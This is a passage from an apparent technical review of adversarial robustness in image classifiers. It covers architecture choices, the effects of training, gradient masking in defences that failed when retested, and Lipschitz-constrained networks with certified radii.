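| Last stage | Reduce width to 40% | Use half as many blocks and less width | Use a single block |
| Depth and width | Keep the first two stages large | Deep and narrow, up to r = 0.7 | Deep and narrow, until training fails |
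| Activation function | No rule | ReLU, or SiLU with longer training | SiLU |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | No rule | Only with an extra skip connection | Ordinary version |

A small last stage is the best-supported design rule, because studies found it with different training methods and on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They shrink the stage in different ways. RobArch still doubles the number of channels in the last stage but uses only one block there, while WRN-34-R keeps all five blocks and makes them narrower.

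Shihua Huang et al. and Peng et al. both favour deep, narrow networks up to a certain depth, but that limit may be partly due to the training method. In the RobArch experiments, very deep networks suffered catastrophic overfitting, which also affected single-step training of Swin-B. Training with several attack steps is less prone to it and might allow deeper networks.

The depth rule may not apply outside image classification either. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained small fully connected networks to detect malicious network traffic, without adversarial training. Under a gradient-sign attack, a network with one hidden layer still caught 70% of the malicious traffic, while one with five hidden layers caught none. On handwritten digits, the deeper network reached 45.1% accuracy and the shallower one 35.3%. The deeper networks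 also had some much wider layers, so the effect is not due to depth alone.

Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement over activation functions. Shihua Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay for each function and found that ReLU usually matched or beat the smooth functions. The smooth functions did well only if weight decay excluded the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. When training lasted 400 epochs and used averaged weights, SiLU outperformed ReLU. In the RobArch experiments, which used single-step training, switching a ResNet-50 to SiLU added 3.6 points, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gained only 1.8 points from the same switch with ordinary adversarial training. Single-step training may therefore exaggerate the advantage of smooth functions.

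It is less clear why the results for squeeze-and-excitation conflict. The ordinary module added 2.2 points to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet but made networks less robust on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from the dataset, the training method or the position of the module, which Peng and colleagues put between the last two convolutions of each block. Testing the same block under both training methods would help settle the question.

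### Convolution against attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Peng and colleagues describe a popular belief that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues tested this in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021) by comparing networks of similar size. After adversarial training on ImageNet, the small transformer DeiT-S was 35.50% accurate under AutoAttack, and a ResNet-50 with GELU was 35.51% accurate. The ResNet's clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 67.38% compared with 66.50%.

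ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, borrows many features from transformers, such as large filters and a first layer that cuts the image into patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh and colleagues found that replacing this patch layer with a few ordinary convolutions made both ConvNeXts and ViTs more robust. In the RobArch experiments, cutting the image into patches improved the original ResNet-50 slightly, but a wider convolutional first layer with later downsampling worked better.

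*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Main operation | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolution | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
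| ViT-B | Attention | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Attention | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

ViT-B's advantage over ResNet-101 in the first two rows may not come from attention, because ViT-B is almost twice as large and was trained for longer with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images). ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a fairer comparison because they have similar sizes and training recipes. Swin-L leads by only 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000.

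ConvNeXt-L also shows how much a design rule can depend on the training used to test it. Peng and colleagues advise against using inverted bottlenecks, which expand the channels inside a block, and against removing activation layers. ConvNeXt does both, yet ConvNeXt-L is far more robust than any RobArch network, though it is about twice the size of the largest one. With the single-step training used for the RobArch comparisons, small versions of ConvNeXt and Swin did not become robust at all. Peng and colleagues suggest that the optimiser and learning rate were unsuitable for them.

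### How much comes from training

Some published results allow a comparison of the effects of architecture and training recipe. The differences below are in AutoAttack accuracy.

| Comparison | What changed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1, CIFAR-10 | Architecture | 2.8 |
| RobustResNet-A1 with basic and advanced training, CIFAR-10 | Training and data | 9.3 |
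| ResNet-50 and the smallest RobArch, ImageNet | Architecture | 9.2 |
| Swin-B in two different studies, ImageNet | Training | 17.5 |

The advanced training of RobustResNet-A1 lasted four times as long, averaged the weights over time and added 500,000 unlabelled images. It raised robust accuracy from 54.42% to 63.70%, over three times the gain from the new architecture. On ImageNet, the RobArch changes made a larger difference, but they started from a ResNet-50, a much older design than ConvNeXt or Swin.

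Peng and colleagues list an adversarially trained Swin-B with 38.61% robust accuracy, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.12% with the same architecture and a newer recipe. This gap is larger than any architectural gain in this section. The newer run started from a network pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the two results alone do not show how much of the improvement came from pre-training and how much from augmentation or other settings. When a transformer beats a ResNet, the lead may come from any of these training differences.

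### Massive activations

Massive activations are a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in transformers, but Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found them in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and in a simple fully connected network with residual connections. In all these networks, they appeared together with a late rise in robustness during training, after accuracy on clean test data had levelled off.

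The proposed explanation concerns the kinks of ReLU. A unit with weights w and bias b has its kink where w·x + b = 0, and an input x lies at a distance of

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

from it. Take weights of 0.6 and 0.8, no bias and an input of (0.1, 0.05). The distance is 0.1, so a small change can push the input across the kink. If the first value grows to 50, the distance becomes about 30. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation can keep an input away from every kink in the network, provided that the weights do not cancel its effect.

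In a test of the link between large activations and robustness, setting the four largest activations in a small ViT to zero reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.84% to 21.88%. Removing four random activations reduced it only to 38.75%. But removing the largest activations also lowered clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so they matter for classifying ordinary images too. Distance from the kinks doesn't guarantee robustness, because a linear model has no kinks and is still easy to attack if its slope is steep.

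### Automated search

Software can search for designs that people might not think of. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a network and keeps the best result. It started from NSGA-Net, a design that an earlier search had produced. To find designs that are robust without special training, they trained each candidate in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and scored it by

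F = 17CA / (C + 16A)

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under the fast gradient sign method. The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, which gives a score of 0.798. At that point, a 10-point rise in clean accuracy adds almost three times as much to the score as a 10-point rise in A.

Early searches sometimes favoured networks that gave nearly every image the same label, because such networks have a high A. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalised any network that assigned more than 90% of images to one class.

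The search had five runs of 400 candidates each. Each candidate trained for up to 30 minutes, so training took at most about 1,000 hours, far less than adversarially training the whole NAS-Bench-201 family.

After longer ordinary training, the best new network classified 44.8% of all test images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 38.0% for NSGA-Net. Both scored close to zero under 20 steps of PGD. With adversarial training, NSGA-Net did better than the new network, scoring about 40% under AutoAttack compared with 34.0%, even though it had only 3.4 million parameters and the new network had 26.7 million.

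Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited the smaller network better. The search target may also explain the result, because robustness to a weak attack after ordinary training poorly predicts robustness after adversarial training. The new network did better when the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel. After adversarial training, it still classified 71.0% of the images it had originally classified correctly under this attack, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net.

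Searches that train their candidates adversarially have produced better networks, but not clearly better ones than human designers have. Shihua Huang and colleagues retrained three automatically designed networks with TRADES at a similar amount of computation. RobNet scored 47.48% under AutoAttack, RACL 51.37% and AdvRush 52.90%. Among human designs, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scored 51.66%, and RobustResNet-A1 scored 54.42% with just over half as many parameters as any of the others.

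### The leading models in 2026

According to Bunzel, the models with the highest AutoAttack scores on RobustBench in July 2026 were a WideResNet-94-16 on CIFAR-10 (75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy) and a Swin-L on ImageNet (62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy). Both use MeanSparse, which is applied after adversarial training and removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average. The CIFAR-10 model drops to second place under an attack adapted to it, and a similar attack might lower the ImageNet score too.

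The leading architectures differ between the datasets, but so does the training data. The best CIFAR-10 models used hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used no additional data. The WideResNet-94-16 has equally deep stages, contrary to the design rules. Swin-L comes closer to the RobArch pattern, with 2, 2, 18 and 2 blocks, but its designers chose those numbers for ordinary accuracy. The newest model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the most robust networks built since then.

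## Three defences that failed when retested

Adversarial logit pairing, k-winners-take-all and a multi-resolution ensemble all matched or beat adversarial training in their designers' own tests. Stronger attacks usually lower a published robust accuracy by a few points, but they removed most of it for these three defences. Logit pairing is a penalty, k-winners-take-all is an activation function, and the ensemble changes both a network's input and how it combines its predictions. All three masked their gradients, as TRADES does in its unstable runs.

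### How gradient masking works

PGD chooses each step from the slope of the loss at the current point. This works only if the slope over a tiny distance resembles the slope over the whole distance that the budget allows. Let g be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and let x be how far the attacker has moved the pixels in some direction, as a share of the pixel range. Suppose that

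g(x) = 1 − 50x

The lead disappears at x = 0.02. A budget of 8/255 allows x to reach 0.031, so the attacker can change the label. The slope is −50 everywhere, so a gradient-based attack succeeds easily.

Now add a small ripple:

g(x) = 1 − 50x + 0.1 sin(1000x)

The ripple changes the lead by at most 0.1, so the label still changes well within the budget. But the slope is now −50 + 100 cos(1000x), which is +50 at the clean image. Following the gradient therefore moves the attack in the wrong direction, and an attack with small steps settles in a dip where the lead is still 0.97.

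A staircase is worse than the ripple because if the network rounded the original lead to the nearest 0.01, the slope would be zero on every step and the gradient would give no direction. In both cases, the attacker can recover the trend by comparing points further apart. With the ripple, the values at x = 0 and x = 0.01 give a slope of about −55. Averaging the slopes over a wider stretch also works for the ripple, but not for the staircase, where every slope is zero.

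Randomness inside the network has a similar effect, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are the raw scores that it computes for the classes before turning them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. Their objective was

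(adversarial training loss) + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z(x) is the list of logits for the clean image and z(x′) is the list for the attacked one. They trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that both images have the same label, but not that one is a version of the other. They hoped that the penalty would supply this missing information.

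A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Suppose the logits are (5, 1) for the clean image and (2, 3) for the attacked one. The penalty is 9 + 4 = 13. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces it to 0.13, but the attack still changes the label. The classification loss only partly discourages such small logits.

Kannan and colleagues found that pairing the logits of random clean images, which usually belonged to different classes, also seemed to make networks robust on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that the networks were learning smaller logits, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. On MNIST, logit squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

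The main result for logit pairing was on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Training with the logit pairing penalty reached 27.9% robust accuracy, compared with 3.9% for the same training without it. The attacks were easier to resist because they had at most 10 steps and aimed at a particular wrong class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Running PGD for longer, until it converged, lowered the network's accuracy to 0.6%, and it chose the attacker's class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack needed more steps than it did on an ordinary network, but it reduced the accuracy of both to roughly zero. Plots of the loss around individual images were bumpier for the defended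 network.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said the figures in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. The retest therefore did not check the 27.9% directly.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more broadly by training their own networks. They compared PGD at its usual settings with a much stronger version that used more steps, larger steps and many random starting points. The table gives robust accuracy at 16/255. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet targeted a random wrong class.

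| Training | CIFAR-10, usual PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD (%) | Tiny ImageNet, usual PGD (%) | Tiny ImageNet, strongest PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Clean and attacked images | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| The same, with logit pairing | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacked images only | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| The same, with logit pairing | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

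On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing ranks first under the usual attack and last under the strongest one. Adversarial logit pairing did better, adding 3 to 4 points when training mixed clean and attacked images, but it made almost no difference when training used only attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain was real robustness or a remaining effect of the distorted loss surface. They also tested a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

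### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately introduced gradient masking, which logit pairing had introduced by accident. They doubted that a highly accurate network could be free of adversarial examples, so they tried to make the examples hard to find.

The k-WTA activation function keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The number k is a fixed share of the layer's outputs, and 10% gave the best results in the paper's main tests.

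If a layer has outputs of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20, and k = 1, only the first output is kept. A unit in the next layer with weights of 3, −2 and 1 then receives 1.50. If a perturbation raises the second output to 0.51, that output is kept instead, and the unit receives −1.02. ReLU would keep all three outputs, so the same perturbation would only lower the unit's input from 0.72 to 0.68.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wider layer, a smaller change in the input is enough to alter the set of winners. In a wide network, almost any perturbation therefore crosses a jump. The jumps disrupt training less, because a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few images, and the loss averages over many.

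They reported these results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy (%) | Claimed robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 |

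Attackers had defeated earlier masking defences by replacing the part that masked the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing them. Xiao and colleagues anticipated this attack on k-WTA. They knew of no such approximation for it, and argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. They also pointed out that attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network did less damage than direct ones.

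Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found this second argument weak in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Separately trained networks can differ greatly internally, even with the same architecture, so attacks often transfer poorly between them whether or not the target is robust. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original tests also did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

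When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for longer on the released networks, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. The loss stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to a clean image. The gradient was accurate on each plateau but contained no information about the next one.

They then averaged the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (They give the latter's claimed accuracy as 50.0%, slightly below the figure in the table.)

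So k-WTA had removed the protection that adversarial training normally gives. Adversarial training can only correct errors that its own attack finds. If the activation function keeps PGD from finding those errors during training, the network never learns to avoid them. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training.

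They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences they had tested. Twelve groups accepted that the attacks worked, and one did not respond. The paper does not name that group, so it is unclear whether Xiao and colleagues accepted the result.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed results close to the best on RobustBench without adversarial training. Their defence has three parts.

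The first defence changes the input. It copies a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies to the original size and stacks them into one input with 12 channels instead of 3. Each copy also gets random noise, a small shift and slight changes in contrast and colour. The idea comes from human vision, where the eye constantly moves and sees an object at varying sharpness.

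The second part takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the predictions from its intermediate layers are often still mostly "dog".

The third part, CrossMax, combines these predictions so that no single one can dominate. Suppose three predictors give the following scores and an attacker has fooled only the third.

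| Predictor | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

The average scores are 1.7 for dog and 7.3 for car, so averaging picks car because of one fooled predictor. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score in each class, which is already zero here. Finally, it takes the median, or another fixed rank, for each class. The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so CrossMax picks dog.

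This also makes gradients less useful. In the example, car's final score comes from the second predictor alone, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the other two. If the attacker raises the second predictor's score for car far enough, another predictor supplies the median and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this cat-and-mouse effect as an advantage.

The defence's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 points above the best existing method. Light adversarial training raised the reported figures to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which the paper presented as further evidence of robustness.

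In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the defence with about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They found that its loss surface was spiky and attacked it with established techniques for such defences. They first measured robust accuracy near zero, but their code contained a mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's output and applied the budget again, so the perturbations could reach 160/255 instead of the intended 8/255.

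Fort found the mistake while trying to reproduce the attack, and the testers acknowledged it. Fort (2025) points out in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that PGD stayed within the budget in each round, so checking only that part of the code would not have revealed the problem.

With the budget enforced, Jie Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They used 100 test images, so either figure could easily be off by 6 or 7 points by chance. Even so, the corrected attack removed most of the claimed robustness.

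Fort replied that the testers had attacked a simplified demonstration version. He tested a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is well above zero but less than half the accuracy originally claimed, and a better attack could lower it.

He also questioned whether every successful attack was a failure of the network. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people, like the network, saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where the original showed the sea. Two images chosen for a lecture are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem when they systematically examined attacked CIFAR-10 images.

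### Warning signs

Researchers can often detect gradient masking without designing a new attack. One check is to increase the perturbation budget until no classifier could succeed. On MNIST, a budget of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so a good attack should leave accuracy no better than guessing. At more commonly used budgets, accuracy should still fall steadily towards zero as the budget grows. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose accuracy stayed above zero even at half the pixel range on MNIST and at 25/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacks were failing, so these results did not show that the defence was strong.

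Another sign is a result that depends heavily on the attack's settings. Robust accuracy should level off as the attack gets more steps and starting points, but with logit squeezing on MNIST it fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. Mosbach and colleagues also tested a network trained with random clean pairs and found that, for some images, only a few of 10,000 random starting points led to an error.

In the unstable TRADES runs, Square Attack found errors that PGD missed, a sign that PGD had overestimated the networks' robustness. But the absence of such errors is little evidence that a network is robust. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reduced accuracy only to 54.1%, while PGD eventually reduced it to 5.0%.

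Researchers can also test the attack itself by checking whether it finds errors they know exist. For the multi-resolution ensemble, Jie Zhang and colleagues report a pass rate of only 60% on such a test.

The way researchers combine attacks also affects how robust a defence appears. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half the images, but on different halves. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies gives 50%, although an attacker who tries both would succeed on every image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, and AutoAttack uses this rule. Xiao and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which would have overstated robustness somewhat even if the attacks had worked well.

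### Adaptive attacks and the limits of AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet all thirteen defences in their study, most of which had faced adaptive attacks in the original papers, lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

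Their successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and often targeted only one or two important parts of a complicated defence. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

AutoAttack applies the same four attacks to every network, which limits what it can show. It is a demanding test for an ordinary ResNet. But if a network adds randomness to its inputs and takes a median over many predictions, its gradients can mislead three of the attacks, and noise can make it hard for the fourth, Square Attack, to detect whether a small random change has helped. The multi-resolution ensemble's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 was about 51 points lower under the corrected adaptive attack than under AutoAttack, whereas most networks on RobustBench lose far less under adapted attacks. More generally,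 Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* that leading attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensembles.

### Why a new architecture is harder to test

A penalty applies only during training. The finished network is still a ResNet or an Inception network with different weights, so existing attacks run on it unchanged and a tester mainly has to run them thoroughly. Engstrom and colleagues defeated logit pairing just by running PGD for longer. A tester can also compare the network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture.

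A new component remains in the network when the attacker computes gradients, so the tester has to work out whether it disrupts the gradients, which part is responsible and how to get round it. For k-WTA, running PGD for longer was not enough, and Tramèr and colleagues had to find another way to estimate the gradient. Attacks on the multi-resolution ensemble needed so much adaptation that experienced testers made a serious mistake. Complicated designs also have many versions, so after one is defeated, people can still argue that another is stronger.

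Some architecture changes avoid this difficulty. Replacing ReLU with GELU makes the loss smoother, and shrinking the last stage of a ResNet leaves its operations the same. The risk is greatest with components that make sudden jumps, add randomness or choose between several outputs. If a defence uses such components and has no proof of robustness, a large reported gain should count as provisional until someone other than the designers has attacked the defence.

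## Networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Logit pairing, k-winners-take-all and the multi-resolution ensemble seemed robust until someone found a better attack. A developer can avoid this risk by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant and using it to calculate, for each image, a distance within which no perturbation can change its predicted label. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that adversarial training offers no such guarantee. The guarantees available so far cover only small perturbations, and the networks that provide them lose accuracy on clean images.

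### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so it can magnify a change by at most the product of what its layers can do separately:

Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer K)

Here Lip is the Lipschitz constant, with changes measured in Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W is the spectral norm of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU never magnifies a change, so it contributes a factor of 1.

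This bound is quick to compute but can be far too high. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a bound of 2^10, or 1,024. But suppose the layers have two units each and no activation functions, and five of them double the first unit and halve the second while the other five do the opposite. Every input then comes out unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if each layer's direction of greatest stretch lines up with that of the layers before it.

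Tighter bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant take much more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gets them from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, but the computation in its basic method grows with the cube of the number of units.

Most researchers therefore build every layer with a norm of 1, which keeps the product at 1 for any depth. Rescaling an ordinary network after training would not improve its guarantee, which depends on the ratio of the network's scores to the bound. Halving the weights of all ten layers (and adjusting the biases to match) would lower the bound from 1,024 to 1, but it would also divide the scores by 1,024. Norms well below 1 shrink the signal too much in deep networks. At 0.9 per layer, it falls to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 layers.

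### From a margin to a certified radius

Let M be the margin, the gap between the network's highest score and its second highest, and let L be the Lipschitz constant. An attacker adds a perturbation of Euclidean length at most r, so the list of scores moves by a length of at most Lr. The most damaging use of that movement is to lower the top score by some amount a and raise a rival's score by the same amount. Such a change has length √(a² + a²) = √2 a, so a is at most Lr/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most 2a = √2 Lr. The label can't change while this is smaller than M, which gives a certified radius of

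M / (√2 L)

With a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.354 (about 90/255) when L = 1 and 0.0003 when L = 1,024. The second radius is smaller than a change of one level out of 255 in a single pixel value.

The certificate needs almost no extra computation because the network already computes the scores. It guarantees that the label will not change, even if the label is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

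*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this research, shows why a large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

These radii are not comparable with the per-pixel budgets in earlier sections. The usual radius for certified networks is 36/255, or 0.141. Within that radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 levels each. A certificate that covered every perturbation within the standard per-pixel budget of 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture and a budget of 4/255, the radius would need to be 6.1.

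### Penalties on the norms

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty to push the layers towards a norm of 1. For each weight matrix W, the penalty is

(λ/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero when W is orthogonal (length-preserving). A gradient step of the right size on this penalty turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

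In practice, developers can run only a few such steps after each weight update, while training on the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and norms slightly above 1 multiply across layers. Fifty layers with a norm of 1.05 each have a product of 11.5, which would divide every certified radius by that factor.

GloRo, a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, puts the bound itself into the loss. It adds an artificial class whose score is the largest value, over all rivals i, of

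(score of class i) + εKᵢ

where Kᵢ bounds how quickly the gap between the predicted class and class i can change. To compute Kᵢ, GloRo multiplies the norms of all layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors. If the artificial class has the highest score, the network cannot certify its prediction at radius ε. Training can avoid this by widening the margin or by reducing the norms. No layer has to have a norm of exactly 1, because the certificate uses whatever norms the finished network has. A penalty can therefore lead to a proof, provided that the developer computes the bound correctly afterwards.

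### Orthogonal layers

A hard constraint restricts training to orthogonal matrices. For example, a rotation in two dimensions depends on a single angle, and every angle gives an orthogonal matrix, so training can adjust the angle freely. For larger matrices, SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions) takes any square matrix θ and computes the exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. The Cayley method and LOT use other formulas to produce orthogonal matrices. AOL only rescales the weights so that the norm is at most 1.

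Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a matrix of free parameters with fewer columns than rows. If V has only one column, W is a reflection. With V = (1, 1), it turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. The formula is exact, whereas SOC has to cut off an infinite series and LOT has to approximate a matrix square root in many steps.

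Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making a filter's own weights orthogonal is not enough. The Cayley method, LOT and Lai and colleagues' BRONet all use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency. At each frequency, a convolution multiplies the channels by a matrix, and these methods make each matrix orthogonal. Every layer has to transform the features and then transform them back, using complex numbers.

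In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a convolution-free architecture of the same name for very large models. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. A filter with weights 0.6 and 0.8 changes distances, even though the squares of its weights add up to 1. It multiplies a uniform area by 1.4 and a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 by 0.2.

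Each LipNeXt block shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes channels using orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of size up to 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer combine information from different parts of the image. Shifting every channel instead of a quarter of them gave 67.4%.

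LipNeXt also applies the constraint in the optimiser's update. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser multiplies each one by a matrix that is very nearly a small rotation, so the network doesn't need to evaluate a formula for orthogonality on every forward pass.

The choice between a penalty and a hard constraint has had little effect on accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained the same overall architecture with seven kinds of layer on CIFAR-10 and 4 million synthetic images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3% with their own layer and 78.1% with a penalty on the norms. LOT scored lowest, at 76.4%, and needed so much memory that the network could fit only 2 of its layers instead of 12. Computation and numerical reliability are better reasons to prefer one method over another.

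### Activation functions, skip connections and normalisation

ReLU never magnifies changes in its input, but it shrinks many of them, and later layers with a norm of 1 can't make up for the loss. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in 2019 to avoid this. It divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group, which leaves the length of the vector unchanged. When each group has two elements, researchers call it MaxMin or MinMax.

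The absolute value function shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. Suppose that a first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and a last layer subtracts the second output from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have a norm of 1. If the network sorts the pair in descending order between these layers, the result is |x|. If it uses ReLU instead, the largest multiple of |x| that a last layer with a norm of 1 can produce is |x|/2. Halving the slope can halve the margin, and therefore the certified radius.

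Skip connections also loosen the bound. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a small network g, so the usual estimate of its constant is 1 + Lip(g). If g has a constant of 1, the estimate is 2 for each block and again 1,024 for ten blocks. The estimate is exact only when x and g(x) point in the same direction, which is unlikely with many units.

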